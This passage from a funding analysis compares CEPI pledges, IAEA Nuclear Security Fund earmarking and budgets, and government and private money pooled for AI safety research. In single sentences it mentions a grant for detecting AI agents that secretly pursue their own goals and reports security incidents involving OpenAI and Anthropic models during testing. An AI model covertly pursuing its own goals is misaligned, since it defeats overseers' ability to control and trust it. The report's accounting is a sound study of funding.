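CEPI 3.0 would cost an average of $720 million a year, more than twice the $340 million a year in core contributions for 2022–2026. But the $720 million is planned spending and includes the carried-over money, so it should be compared with earlier spending, which was probably lower than contributions. If CEPI has been spending $300 million a year on its core programme, the top of the range estimated above, the plan would increase annual spending to 2.4 times that level.

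The increase is smaller if we compare contributions. CEPI is asking for $2.5 billion in new money, or $500 million a year. With the early contributions already in the April overview, the total is about $520 million a year, roughly 50% more than in the current period.

Donors have since announced these pledges:

| Donor | Announced | Amount | Years covered | Part for 2027–2031, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
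| European Union | May 2026 | €73.7 million | 2026–2027 | about 43 |
| Singapore | May 2026 | $12 million | 2027–2030 | 12 |
| Norway | September 2026 | NOK 1 billion | 2027–2031 | 106 |
| United Kingdom | September 2026 | up to £100 million | 2027–2031 | up to 134 |

CEPI (2026) announced the EU's pledge in support of its new programme, but half of the money is for 2026, the last year of the old one. The pledge keeps EU funding at its current level of about €37 million a year ($43 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate), equal to about an eighth of CEPI's core contributions. The money comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, whose seven-year budget ends in 2027, which may be why the pledge ends then too. If the EU continued at the same rate until 2031, it would add about $172 million.

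Ethiopia joined Norway and Britain in the September announcement of a combined $240 million. The Norwegian and British amounts alone add up to that total, so Ethiopia's share is either too small to change the rounded figure or not yet fixed.

Some of the British money may not be new. The April overview already listed $26.81 million from Britain, which is about £20 million at the September exchange rate and exactly a fifth of the new maximum. That may have been the first year of the same five-year contribution, in which case the September pledge added only about $107 million.

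Norway will also still be paying for the 2020 bonds during the new programme. If its ten instalments are equal, it owes IFFIm NOK 800 million between 2027 and 2030. With its new pledge of NOK 1 billion, Norway would pay NOK 1.8 billion during the programme, but CEPI could spend only the NOK 1 billion on new work.

The four pledges add up to about $295 million for 2027–2031, or $268 million if the British figures overlap. That is 12% or 11% of CEPI's $2.5 billion target. CEPI gave the same target in May and September, so it seems to be the original request rather than the remaining gap. If so, donors have yet to pledge about $2.2 billion for a programme that begins on 1 January.

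CEPI could still reach its target after a slow start, because donors often give during a programme. The EU, for instance, pledged its 2026 contribution in May 2026. CEPI can also draw on money it has carried over. The $1.1 billion it had already secured and the $295 million in later pledges would let it spend about $280 million a year until 2031, even without further donations. That would probably be enough to continue the core programme at close to its recent pace, but much of the older money is tied to existing vaccine projects, which leaves less for the new work that CEPI 3.0 is meant to fund.

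## How earmarking limits the IAEA Nuclear Security Fund

Estimating CEPI's annual spending meant working backwards from what it had raised and what it expected to have left. The Nuclear Security Fund is easier to follow, because the IAEA carries out the fund's work itself and reports what it spends each year. Even so, the fund had four different sizes in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025):

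| Figure for 2024 | € million | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves at the end of the year | 67 | Money in the fund that the IAEA had not yet spent |
| Contributions | about 43 | What donors gave or promised during the year |
| Expenditure | 33 | What the IAEA spent on the work |
| Budget allotment | 28 | What the IAEA set aside for projects |

The €43 million is an estimate, because the IAEA doesn't state total contributions. It reports that donors gave €3.9 million without tying it to specific activities, and that this was 9% of contributions. Both numbers are rounded, so the total could be from about €40 million to €47 million.

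The budget allotment is closest to what this report calls approved funding. The IAEA defines it as money set aside to carry out a project and considers it a better guide than revenue to what donors have made available. The agency's accounting rules count some gifts as revenue only after the IAEA has finished the work and reported on it, possibly in a later year.

The fund's reserves fell from €68 million to €67 million during 2024 while it spent €33 million, so it must have received about €32 million. That is more than the allotment but well short of the €43 million in contributions, which probably includes money that donors had promised but not yet paid, such as later instalments of multi-year gifts.

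Whether the fund grew in 2024 also depends on the figure used. Contributions rose by about 70% from roughly €25 million in 2023, a total estimated from that year's flexible money, which was about €2 million, or 8% of contributions. The fund's allotment fell by 42%, from €48 million to €28 million. Its revenue fell by €4.2 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). Expenditure barely changed.

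### Five years of expenditure

The IAEA publishes each year's allotment and expresses expenditure as a percentage of it. Multiplying the two gives the expenditure for the years in which the review's text doesn't state it:

| Year | Allotment, € million | Expenditure as a share of allotment | Expenditure, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | 16% | 15 |
| 2021 | 23 | 107% | 25 |
| 2022 | 20 | 135% | 27 |
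| 2023 | 48 | 67% | 32 |
| 2024 | 28 | 116% | 33 |
| Five years together | 213 | 62% | 132 |

Expenditure rose every year and averaged about €26 million, while allotments fluctuated. The 2020 allotment of €94 million was more than three and a half times average annual expenditure, so it does not represent a normal year's spending.

The 2020 figure is probably so high because the IAEA records an allotment when it sets money aside, and donors often give for several years at once. The European Union, for example, is contributing €7.2 million to a programme that runs from 2024 to 2027. If the IAEA allotted all of it in 2024, that one gift would account for a quarter of the year's total. The IAEA doesn't explain the 2020 figure, but a few large multi-year gifts could have produced it. In 2021 and 2022 the agency spent about €52 million but allotted only €43 million, so it must have used money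 from earlier years.

The COVID-19 pandemic also reduced spending in 2020, because the IAEA held fewer events in person, but it explains only part of the 16% spending rate. With the 2019 allotment of €28 million, the same €15 million of expenditure would have given a rate of 54%.

Adding up allotments over several years may also overstate the money the fund received. From 2020 to 2024, allotments exceeded expenditure by €81 million. If all of that difference had stayed in the fund, its reserves at the end of 2024 would have been at least €81 million, but they were €67 million. Some allotments may have covered money that donors had yet to pay. The IAEA also reports that it moved unused funds from 2022 to activities it had postponed until 2023, so the total may count some money twice.

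The percentages are a weak measure of efficiency, though the IAEA treats them as a sign of it and points out that some of the highest came in 2022 to 2024. The highest percentage of the five years, 135% in 2022, came in the year with the smallest allotment, and the agency spent more in 2023, when the percentage was only 67%. If a donor signs a large agreement in December, the year's percentage falls even if the agency works just as well. The cost of a training course or an expert mission would be a better measure of efficiency.

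Spending on different kinds of work can change a lot even when the total is steady. In 2024 the IAEA spent over 120% more than in 2023 on developing guidance for governments, over 60% more on education and training, almost 50% more on nuclear forensics (tracing where seized material came from) and over 30% more on the security of radioactive sources. The total rose by only about €1 million, so spending on other work must have fallen. Some of the fall might be due to lower building and equipment costs at the nuclear security training centre the IAEA opened near Vienna in October 2023.

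### Why work went unfunded while the fund held €67 million

Donors restricted 91% of their 2024 contributions to particular activities, compared with 92% in 2023. The IAEA keeps a list of projects that it has offered to donors but that nobody has yet agreed to pay for. It says donors' conditions prevent it from using the money it already has for these projects.

An invented example shows how a fund can be short of money and have money left over at the same time. Suppose three donors give 100 units between them:

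- One gives 50 for radiation detectors, but countries need only 30 units' worth of them this year.
- One gives 41 for a training centre, which costs exactly 41.
- One gives 9 for whatever the agency needs most.

The agency also wants to write guidance on transporting nuclear material, which would cost 20 units. All the planned work would cost 91 units, less than the 100 it has received. But it can put only the 9 flexible units towards the guidance, so that project is 11 units short while 20 units earmarked for detectors go unspent. If all the money were flexible, the agency could pay for everything and have 9 units left.

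Earmarking matters less when the donor and the agency would fund the same things. In the example, the earmark for the training centre changed nothing, because the agency would have spent 41 on it anyway. With more flexible money, the agency could also offset earmarks by moving its own funds away from whatever donors already cover. Because 9% of its money is flexible, it has little room to do this.

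The €67 million in reserves does not mean the IAEA could have paid for its whole list of unfunded projects. The reserves equalled about two years' spending at the 2024 rate, and the agency was already using them for its 2025 work plans and for projects it had agreed with donors. Even a fully flexible fund would need to keep money for projects that take several years, as the Pandemic Fund does. The reserves and the list together show that donors' conditions had some effect, but the size of that effect depends on how much of the €67 million the IAEA would have moved if it could.

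The 91% figure also includes all restricted gifts, however loose or tight their conditions. A gift for nuclear security training anywhere in the world would count as earmarked, and so would a gift for one course in one city, although the first leaves the agency far more freedom.

Donors have good reasons to set conditions. A ministry has to tell its parliament what the money bought, and "training for border guards in 12 countries" is easier to defend than a share of a general budget. Some donors might give less, or nothing, if they couldn't set conditions. If so, removing the conditions would make the fund more flexible but smaller, and the agency might be able to do less. The IAEA's figures don't show what donors would have given on other terms, so we can't tell from them whether this would happen.

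Flexible contributions nearly doubled in 2024, from €2 million to €3.9 million, but their share rose by only one percentage point because restricted contributions grew almost as fast. The share of the agency's nuclear security events that were co-funded also rose, from 31% in 2023 to 49% in 2024. If co-funding means combining several donors' gifts, it can pay for events that no single restricted gift would cover, though someone has to find gifts with compatible conditions.

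In March 2026, the European Union told the IAEA's board that a "significant funding shortfall" remained in some parts of the nuclear security programme. The statement, published by the European External Action Service, called on other donors to give more. More money would help only if donors earmarked it for the unfunded projects or gave it without conditions.

### What three Canadian agreements pay for

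Canada publishes its agreements with the fund one by one, so readers can see how specific the conditions can be. *Protecting nuclear materials and facilities and deterring cyberattacks*, a record from Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, covers an agreement worth C$4,654,501 that runs from March 2026 to July 2028. The money is for at least six meetings of a working group on small modular reactors (compact nuclear power plants that companies can partly build in factories), one international conference on transporting nuclear material and another on computer security.

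The agreement specifies the fourth and third conferences in their series, so the IAEA probably couldn't use the money for, say, radiation detectors without asking Canada first. Allotments are also a poor guide to annual activity. The IAEA planned both conferences for 2026, but the agreement lasts for nearly two and a half years. The C$4.65 million would come to about C$1.9 million a year if spread evenly, but recording it all at once would add the full amount to 2026.

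A second agreement makes it unclear what belongs in the fund. Global Affairs Canada's *Ongoing monitoring of Iran by the International Atomic Energy Agency* records a C$2 million grant to the Nuclear Security Fund for 2025. The grant's stated purpose is to monitor and verify whether Iran keeps its nuclear non-proliferation commitments, and one expected result is to constrain Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons.

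The IAEA normally checks that governments aren't secretly making weapons through a separate programme, nuclear verification, which has its own budget and inspectors. A third agreement, for which Global Affairs Canada again lists the fund as the recipient, also includes some verification work. It covers equipment for IAEA inspection staff and help for Ukrainian nuclear facilities with safety, security and verification.

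There are two plausible explanations. The Canadian programme that made all three payments aims to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction in general, and its staff may enter the fund's name for any payment to the IAEA. In that case, adding up the Canadian records would overstate what Canada gives for nuclear security, but the IAEA's own totals would be unaffected. Alternatively, the money may pass through the fund, in which case the fund's totals include some verification work. The sum is small either way, since C$2 million was about €1.3 million, or 4% of the fund's annual spending. The larger risk is in adding up a fund's income from donors' databases, since any of them could contain the same error.

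The Iranian grant also shows the risk of restricting money to a narrow purpose. In June 2025, halfway through the grant's term, the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities forced IAEA inspectors to leave the country. Some monitoring continued, notably at the Russian-supplied Bushehr power plant, and the agency can do part of the work from Vienna. But if the agency could no longer spend all the money as planned, it would have needed Canada's consent to use the rest elsewhere.

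### Nuclear security in the regular budget

The fund's €33 million excludes the nuclear security work that the IAEA pays for from members' dues. The agency's budget groups this work with nuclear safety, which covers accident prevention. The IAEA reports spending €39.9 million of its regular budget on the two together in 2024. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allows €42.8 million for them in each of 2026 and 2027.

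The real amount for nuclear security must be well below these figures, because nuclear security is Programme 3.5 in the agency's numbering and so shares the money with at least four other programmes. If five programmes had divided the €39.9 million equally, nuclear security would have received €8 million, and the IAEA's total spending on it in 2024 would have been about €41 million, with 80% coming from the fund. If all €39.9 million had gone to nuclear security, the fund's share would still have been 45%.

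In 2024, the IAEA used 96.7% of its regular budget for safety and security and 116% of the Nuclear Security Fund's allotment. These rates are hard to compare because the regular budget is an annual allowance, so spending usually stays just below it. Spending from the fund can exceed 100% of the allotment because it includes money allotted in earlier years.

The regular budget is also shrinking in real terms. The IAEA proposed a 2026–2027 budget that would keep pace with prices, but member states agreed only to keep it flat in euros. The IAEA puts the difference at €51 million over two years. If the cut fell evenly on all programmes, safety and security would lose about €5 million of purchasing power.

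Cuts of this kind push work towards voluntary money. The 2026 budget lists €159.4 million of planned activities across the whole agency that the regular budget doesn't cover, equal to more than a third of the €436.1 million the regular budget provides for operations. The IAEA hopes donors will pay for them. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 Korea Times column co-written by a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors general, describes how some governments held down the agency's dues for decades and then gave voluntarily to the programmes they considered vital. It warns that this can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. A rise in voluntary contributions may also partly replace dues that governments declined to increase, so it shouldn't automatically count as extra effort.

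### When members pay late

The €42.8 million is also approved funding, which the agency can spend only if members pay their dues. At the end of 2024, members owed €48.8 million, including debts from earlier years, equal to 11.5% of that year's dues. A year later they owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of 2025 dues, according to the EU (2026), which called the increase unprecedented.

The IAEA nevertheless used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, keeping up its spending for a time while its cash ran down. In November 2025 the director general, Rafael Grossi, was already warning of a serious cash shortage, as the EU (2025) noted in a statement to the board. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* reports that by June 2026 more than half of the member states had not paid, including some of those with the largest dues, and that Grossi said the agency could cover its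 operations only until mid-August. In September the Korea Times column described the crisis as ongoing and said the agency had to reschedule some planned activities and drop others.

Members' debts at different times of year aren't comparable, because many members have yet to pay for the current year by September and much of the money arrives in the last few months. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that members owed more than €200 million in September 2023, during an earlier crisis, compared with €124.2 million at the end of 2025.

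The IAEA has proposed raising its Working Capital Fund, a reserve that covers gaps until dues arrive, to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU supports this. The fund would then hold about €37 million, or a month's spending, which is less than a third of what members owed at the end of 2025.

Earmarking helps protect gifts to the fund in a crisis like this, because the agency normally can't use money given for a conference on transport security to pay an inspector's salary. Donors can relax the rule, and in 2023 Grossi thanked the United States for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. But if late dues forced the agency to leave posts empty or close meeting rooms, some of the fund's projects could stall even though their donors had already paid. The fund's reserves would then rise because of the delay, and a reader looking only at the balance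 might think the programme was better funded.

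## How much money states have pooled for AI safety

The IAEA reports its spending on nuclear security every year, and the World Bank reports what the Pandemic Fund received and paid out. Joint money for AI safety has no trustee or comparable accounts, so a count has to start from press releases, guidance for grant applicants and ministers' answers to Parliament. Most of the money is in the Alignment Project, which has about £27 million. In November 2024, governments and charities also announced a package of a little over $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Governments supplied only part of the money for each. The count excludes money for widening access to AI, which serves another purpose.

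### From £15 million to £27 million

Britain launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, and official documents differ on the opening sum. The UK government's press release from that day, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gives "over £15 million". The government's notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, gives exactly £15 million, as does *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute's answers to questions from researchers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of a minister's answer, gives "up to £15m". The difference between these figures is probably small.

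UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million and the first 60 grants in February 2026. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded about one in thirteen. The winners work in eight countries. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million.

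It's unclear whether the whole £27 million went to them. The UK government's February press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes the money as "now available" and promises a second round of grants in the summer. Two weeks later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described a consortium "distributing up to £27m" in *Artificial Intelligence*, another written answer to Parliament. The project's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, has since changed its wording and now describes over £27 million as "awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

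"Awarded" means the funding has been approved, while "available" could mean anything from a pledge to cash in an account. For example, if the institute had kept back £10 million for a second round, the February awards would have totalled £17 million.

"Awarded" is probably more accurate. OpenAI's announcement of its contribution, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, describes the money as a way to fund more projects that had already passed expert review in the current round. The second round never opened. According to the institute's website, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, which would be odd if several million pounds were still unallocated. The institute expects to run other academic grant programmes, but nothing suggests that foreign governments will pay into them.

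Funding for the first round therefore seems to have nearly doubled between the call for proposals and the awards. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, and OpenAI's contribution would have paid for about 12.

### Who chooses the projects and who pays

The institute's answers to applicants describe how a proposal becomes a grant:

1. A researcher sends an outline through the funding portal of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry to which the institute belongs.
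2. Institute staff, called research sponsors, shortlist outlines and help the applicants improve them. In the first round they shortlisted 101.
3. A panel that excludes those sponsors assesses the full proposals, and a selection board makes the decision.
4. The funder, or several funders together, sign an agreement with the researcher's university or other host organisation.
5. The host does the work, reports on it, and receives its money monthly in arrears.

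Until the selection board makes its decision, this looks like a pooled fund, with one call, one set of criteria and one board. After that, it looks more like a group of separate funders. The agreement is with "the funder(s)", and different funders can pay for different projects. Some funders may add their own scoring methods, and only some accept applications from companies.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, put $1 million into the Alignment Project and used it for four projects, all in Canada (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each project gets $165,000 for one year, plus computing resources and expert support. If those are Canadian dollars, each grant is worth about £90,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's average grant.

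This counts as coordinated money under the definitions used so far, because Canada and Britain announced it together but the dollars went through a Canadian programme to Canadian universities. The four grants of $165,000 account for $660,000 of the $1 million committed. The remaining $340,000 would be enough to extend two of the projects for a second year, which CIFAR mentions as a possibility, though it may also cover the computing.

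OpenAI's contribution is closer to pooling in the usual sense. Its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) grant does not create a separate selection process or influence the existing one. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that also backs the project, helps administer the grant, so the money may never pass through a British government account. Still, the best-documented contribution distributed to projects through one shared process comes from a company rather than a state.

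Payments are harder to track. The Pandemic Fund sends out cash before the work is done, whereas Alignment Project grantees usually spend first and claim afterwards, so the amount the project has paid out is a low estimate of the research already done. In exceptional cases, the institute may agree to a single advance payment.

The guidance recommends 6 to 24 months for most projects. Suppose they all began in March 2026 and cost the same each month. By early December the funders would have paid for nine months of work:

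- If every project lasts 24 months, they have paid about £10 million.
- If the average is 15 months, they have paid about £16 million.
- If every project lasted 6 months, they have paid all £27 million.

The British institute's money was probably spent fastest, because the guidance recommends only four to six months for projects that the institute funds directly. Late starts would lower all of these estimates except the one for the institute, since a six-month project that began as late as May would be over by now.

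### The governments' share

UK AISI lists sixteen backers, and the announcements attach a sum to only three of them:

| Kind of backer | Names | Amount stated |
|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | none |
| Other governments' institutes | Canadian AI Safety Institute, Australian AI Safety Institute | none |
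| Charity with government funding | CIFAR | $1 million |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI £5.6 million; Amazon up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Foundations, investors and other private funders | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | none |

The sixteen named partners may not have made sixteen separate cash contributions. The Canadian institute and CIFAR may well account for a single contribution, since CIFAR made its grants under the institute's own research programme and the February press release lists only CIFAR. The government also invited partners to offer computing or venture capital instead of grants. Some of the British bodies may have given no cash. Charlotte Deane, who heads the engineering and physical sciences council within UK Research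 and Innovation, spoke at the launch of "coordinating our efforts" with the institute, and ARIA's representative spoke of opportunities to partner.

The top of the range for the governments' share, £21.4 million, is the £27 million total minus OpenAI's £5.6 million. The true figure is lower because the other nine private backers must also have given something.

The bottom of the range needs assumptions. Suppose that:

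- the £15 million at launch included Amazon's £5 million of credits;
- private backers supplied half of the remaining £10 million;
- the £6.4 million that arrived in February besides OpenAI's money was all private, apart from small sums.

Governments would then have given about £5 million. Each assumption is on the pessimistic side. For instance, the £15 million was for "distribution" to research proposals, which sounds more like cash than credits, and the launch press release lists the credits separately from the grants. But none is far-fetched, so the state share is between £5 million and £21 million. The upper half of that range is perhaps a little more likely because the British institute leads the project.

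Companies that apply may receive venture capital investments in exchange for shares, while universities and charities receive grants. It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes any such investments, which the investors hope to recover with a profit.

Three states fund the Alignment Project: Britain, Canada and Australia. Canada's contribution appears to be about £0.5 million and Australia's is unstated, so Britain very likely supplied most of the government money. Canada pays only for projects it chooses itself. If Australia does the same, the only state money allocated through shared decisions is British. In that case, states have strictly speaking pooled nothing, and the Alignment Project is a British fund with private co-funders and foreign partners.

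### The $11 million for research on AI-generated content

The network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members presented a joint research agenda on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video that AI systems produce. The worries behind it include fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children or of people who never consented. The fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, from the US standards agency that then housed the American institute, has "more than $11 million" for this research:

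| Contributor | Amount | Term | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $3.8 million | the 2025 fiscal year | USAID, the US foreign aid agency |
| Australia | A$2.2 million ($1.42 million) | every year, with no end date | CSIRO, the national science agency |
| South Korea | $1.8 million | every year for four years | the Korean AI safety institute's programme |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | unstated | its own grants |
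| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | unstated | its own grants |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million | 2025 | support for the research agenda |

The amounts add up to $11.27 million, which shows that the organisers' headline figure includes one year of the Australian and Korean money and all of the other contributions. The total would be $16.67 million with all four Korean years, and $20.93 million with four Australian years as well. Adding annual sums to one-off gifts requires choosing a period, and here counting four years instead of one nearly doubles the total.

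Governments account for $7.02 million of the first-year total, or 62%. The three governments share only a research agenda, and each spends its own money through its own agency, so none of it is pooled. NIST's wording suggests some of the research was already under way, because Australia "is investing" its annual sum while Korea "will commit" to one. Existing programmes that were relabelled would count as coordination but not as new money.

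The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and charities finance, did follow up with grants. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI developers, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. The fund awarded the money through several calls for proposals, on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the testing of AI agents, and synthetic content. If it split the money evenly between those subjects, which it may not have done, about $1.25 million went to synthetic content, slightly more than the $1 million it had promised. One grant is for tools to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and another is for detecting biological threats.

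### What happened to the American $3.8 million

Even on paper, USAID's was the most loosely defined of the government contributions. The agency set the money aside for "safe and responsible AI" in the countries where it worked, covering training, research and the deployment of AI. The money might support research on synthetic content, but a project that taught officials in a partner country to use AI responsibly would also have qualified, even if it did no work on the research agenda.

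USAID designated the money only two months before a new administration took office, and an agency that designates a sum still has to choose recipients and sign agreements before it can pay anyone. On 20 January 2025 the president froze new foreign aid pending a review. In March the administration announced that it had cancelled more than 80% of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained. The fiscal year in which USAID meant to use the $3.8 million ended three months later.

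Some of the $3.8 million may have been paid if USAID had added it to an existing grant before the freeze, or the State Department may have kept a project going. NIST still listed the $3.8 million when it updated its fact sheet in February 2025, after the freeze, but that doesn't show whether any of it was paid. The amount paid was most likely close to zero. Leaving out the $3.8 million reduces the governments' first-year share from $7.02 million to $3.22 million, less than half of what the three had announced.

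A change of administration left an American pledge to the Pandemic Fund unsigned, but the American money already in the fund's trust account stayed there. USAID's money was not held in such an account. A common fund protects money that donors have already paid in, whereas governments that only coordinate their spending each keep their own money until it is spent and can change their minds before then.

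### The network and the scientific panels

The network appears to have no common budget. At its founding, its ten members described it as a forum for bringing together technical expertise, and a NIST fact sheet listed governance, structure and meeting schedule as matters still to discuss. Neither that fact sheet nor UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which describes the network's work after its name change in December 2025, mentions dues, a joint account or a secretariat with its own funds.

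The cost of the network's activities is mostly the salaries and travel of people whom the national institutes already employ. In the network's first joint exercise, technical experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model for general academic knowledge, false answers about a given text, and ability in several languages. In December 2025 members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, so they did not have to organise a separate event. Britain, the coordinator for 2026, leads the writing of guidance on good practice.

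The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, has a similar arrangement. Governments agreed to it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers, while the British institute supplies the secretariat. Britain therefore bears most of the visible running cost, and the rest is mainly the time of international experts.

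The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, comes closer to pooling in the strict sense. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, with support from UN staff. All 193 member states pay into the UN's regular budget, so any of this work funded from that budget has more contributors than any other AI item here.

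The panel's cost is probably small. As a hypothetical example, ten staff at $200,000 each and two meetings a year for 40 people at $5,000 per person per meeting would cost $2.4 million a year. The panel covers the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, and it reviews research but doesn't fund any. It is better to leave its cost out of the total than to guess how much of it is for safety.

### National money that looks international

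The British institute's own budget is much larger than any sum that states have pooled for AI safety. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in the 2025/26 financial year and £240 million over the following four years, or £60 million a year. The £60 million was meant to maintain current operations, though a flat budget would buy a little less each year. DSIT treats these figures as a guide and can move money between years or programmes.

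In October 2026, the UK government added £120 million after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The spending period is unstated. If the institute spends the money over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would be about £100 million a year. Over five years, it would be £84 million a year if the planned £60 million a year continues. The £120 million alone is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

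Canada's institute is smaller. Canada founded it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR's $1 million for the Alignment Project is about 2% of that, if both sums are in Canadian dollars and come from the same budget.

The institute also funds research abroad through its own grants. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund with up to £200,000 per project, open to researchers worldwide, and an earlier scheme on the wider social risks of AI that supported 20 projects. These are national grants rather than pooled money, because Britain alone pays for them and decides who receives them, although a list of recipients would look as international as the Alignment Project's.

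The largest recent announcement is the UK's October package, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at around £600 million, mostly for defence against health and security threats from AI. The biggest part is for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens. Narayan wants the laboratory to become a major global institution, but the public money is British.

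The package also shows how easily company support can change a headline figure. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the laboratory's backing as "up to £300mn" from government and companies. That equals the £100 million of public money plus the £200 million of model credits, or free use of their AI systems, that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to the biosecurity work. If the figure is the sum of those two amounts, two-thirds of it is neither cash nor public money.

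Adding the institute's budget to the Alignment Project's funding would also risk counting some money twice, because the institute presumably paid its share of the project from its own allocation. If that share was £10 million, for example, the £66 million for 2025/26 includes some or all of it, depending on which year the grants fall due.

Since February 2026 the new money has gone to national programmes, and the pooled effort has lost its promised second round. In that time Britain has put several times as much into its own programmes as all the Alignment Project's backers together had put into that project.

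### Narrow, middle and wide counts

The totals below use an exchange rate of $1.34 to the pound, close to the rate in the three announcements that give both currencies. They are cumulative, covering money announced between November 2024 and early December 2026. They leave out USAID's $3.8 million, the UN panel and all national budgets.

| Count | What it includes | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Government money in the Alignment Project, without the Canadian grants to Canadian projects | 7 to 28 |
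| Middle | The narrow count, plus the Canadian grants and the Australian and Korean money for research on synthetic content | 11 to 42 |
| Wide | The whole Alignment Project and the whole synthetic-content package, including companies and charities | 44 to 53 |

The narrow count is the £5 million to £21 million worked out above. The range is wide because the British government has never said how much of the project is its own money. A single figure from the institute would remove most of the uncertainty. If Britain had put in £12 million and Australia £1 million, for example, the narrow count would be about $17 million. The narrow count also assumes that all state money outside Canada goes into a common pot. If Australia chooses and pays for its own projects, no two states share a pot and the strict count is zero.

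The middle count adds about $0.7 million for Canada. It also adds Australian and Korean money, with one year of both ($3.22 million) at the low end and four years of both ($12.88 million) at the high end. Korea announced four years of funding. Australia gave no end date, so four years is a guess to match Korea's. Most of the spread in the middle count still comes from uncertainty about the Alignment Project.

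The wide count is the firmest of the three because it doesn't require separating public from private money. The Alignment Project's £27 million counts as $36 million regardless of who gave it. The rest of the count depends on how many years of the Australian and Korean programmes are included. It is also unclear whether the £27 million includes Amazon's credits. If it does, up to $6.7 million of the wide count isn't cash; otherwise, the project is worth more than £27 million.

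All three counts are lower if they include only money already paid, not money announced. If its projects last 15 months, the Alignment Project has paid out about $22 million. Two years of Korean and Australian money would add $6.4 million, and the charities' share of the synthetic-content package would add another $4.25 million if they have paid all of it. The wide count would then be about $32 million, assuming every government and charity has paid on schedule.

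## How contributions in kind are valued

None of the counts of AI safety funding puts a value on the hours that national AI safety institutes spend working together. When members of their network test an AI system jointly, each pays its own engineers, finds its own computers and arranges its own access. These contributions in kind make up most of what governments give to the network.

In 2026 the members finished their first guide to good practice in testing AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute published a paper alongside it on what testers should put first when time, computing, access and expertise are limited. Some of these resources are hard to value. Access to an unreleased model, for example, may have no price because its developer doesn't sell it.

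The established funds depend less on gifts in kind than the Alignment Project does. CEPI and the Pandemic Fund raise cash, although the Pandemic Fund's co-financing includes some in-kind support. At the IAEA, recorded gifts in kind came to 4% of voluntary contributions in 2024. Amazon's cloud credits alone could be worth almost a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million in funding.

### One gift, several prices

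Suppose a government lends an expert to an international agency for a year. The gift has at least three possible values:

| Method | In this example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | What a consultancy would charge for the same work | €250,000 |
| What the recipient would otherwise have paid | The cost of hiring someone at the IAEA's average staff cost | €147,000 |
| Cost to the giver | The salary and benefits that the government pays the expert | €100,000 |

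The €250,000 and €100,000 figures are invented. The €147,000 is an average from the IAEA's 2024 accounts, calculated by dividing the €397 million the agency spent on salaries and benefits by the 2,697 employees who belonged to the UN pension fund. The average includes office staff as well as scientists, so a senior specialist would cost more.

Any of these values can change with the circumstances. If the agency would have managed without the expert, the loan saved it nothing. If the government had little work for the expert that year, the loan cost it almost nothing beyond a salary it was already paying, but if it hired a replacement, it had to pay that person too.

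Market price suits comparisons of the help itself, because it gives the same work the same value wherever the expert comes from. If contributions are valued by cost to the giver, a year of an American engineer's work might count for several times as much as a Kenyan engineer's, although both countries belong to the AI network and the two engineers might do the same job. Cost to the giver is better for comparing how much governments give, because cash contributions also measure what taxpayers gave up, so cash and in-kind contributions can be listed in the same table.

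### What the accounting rules require

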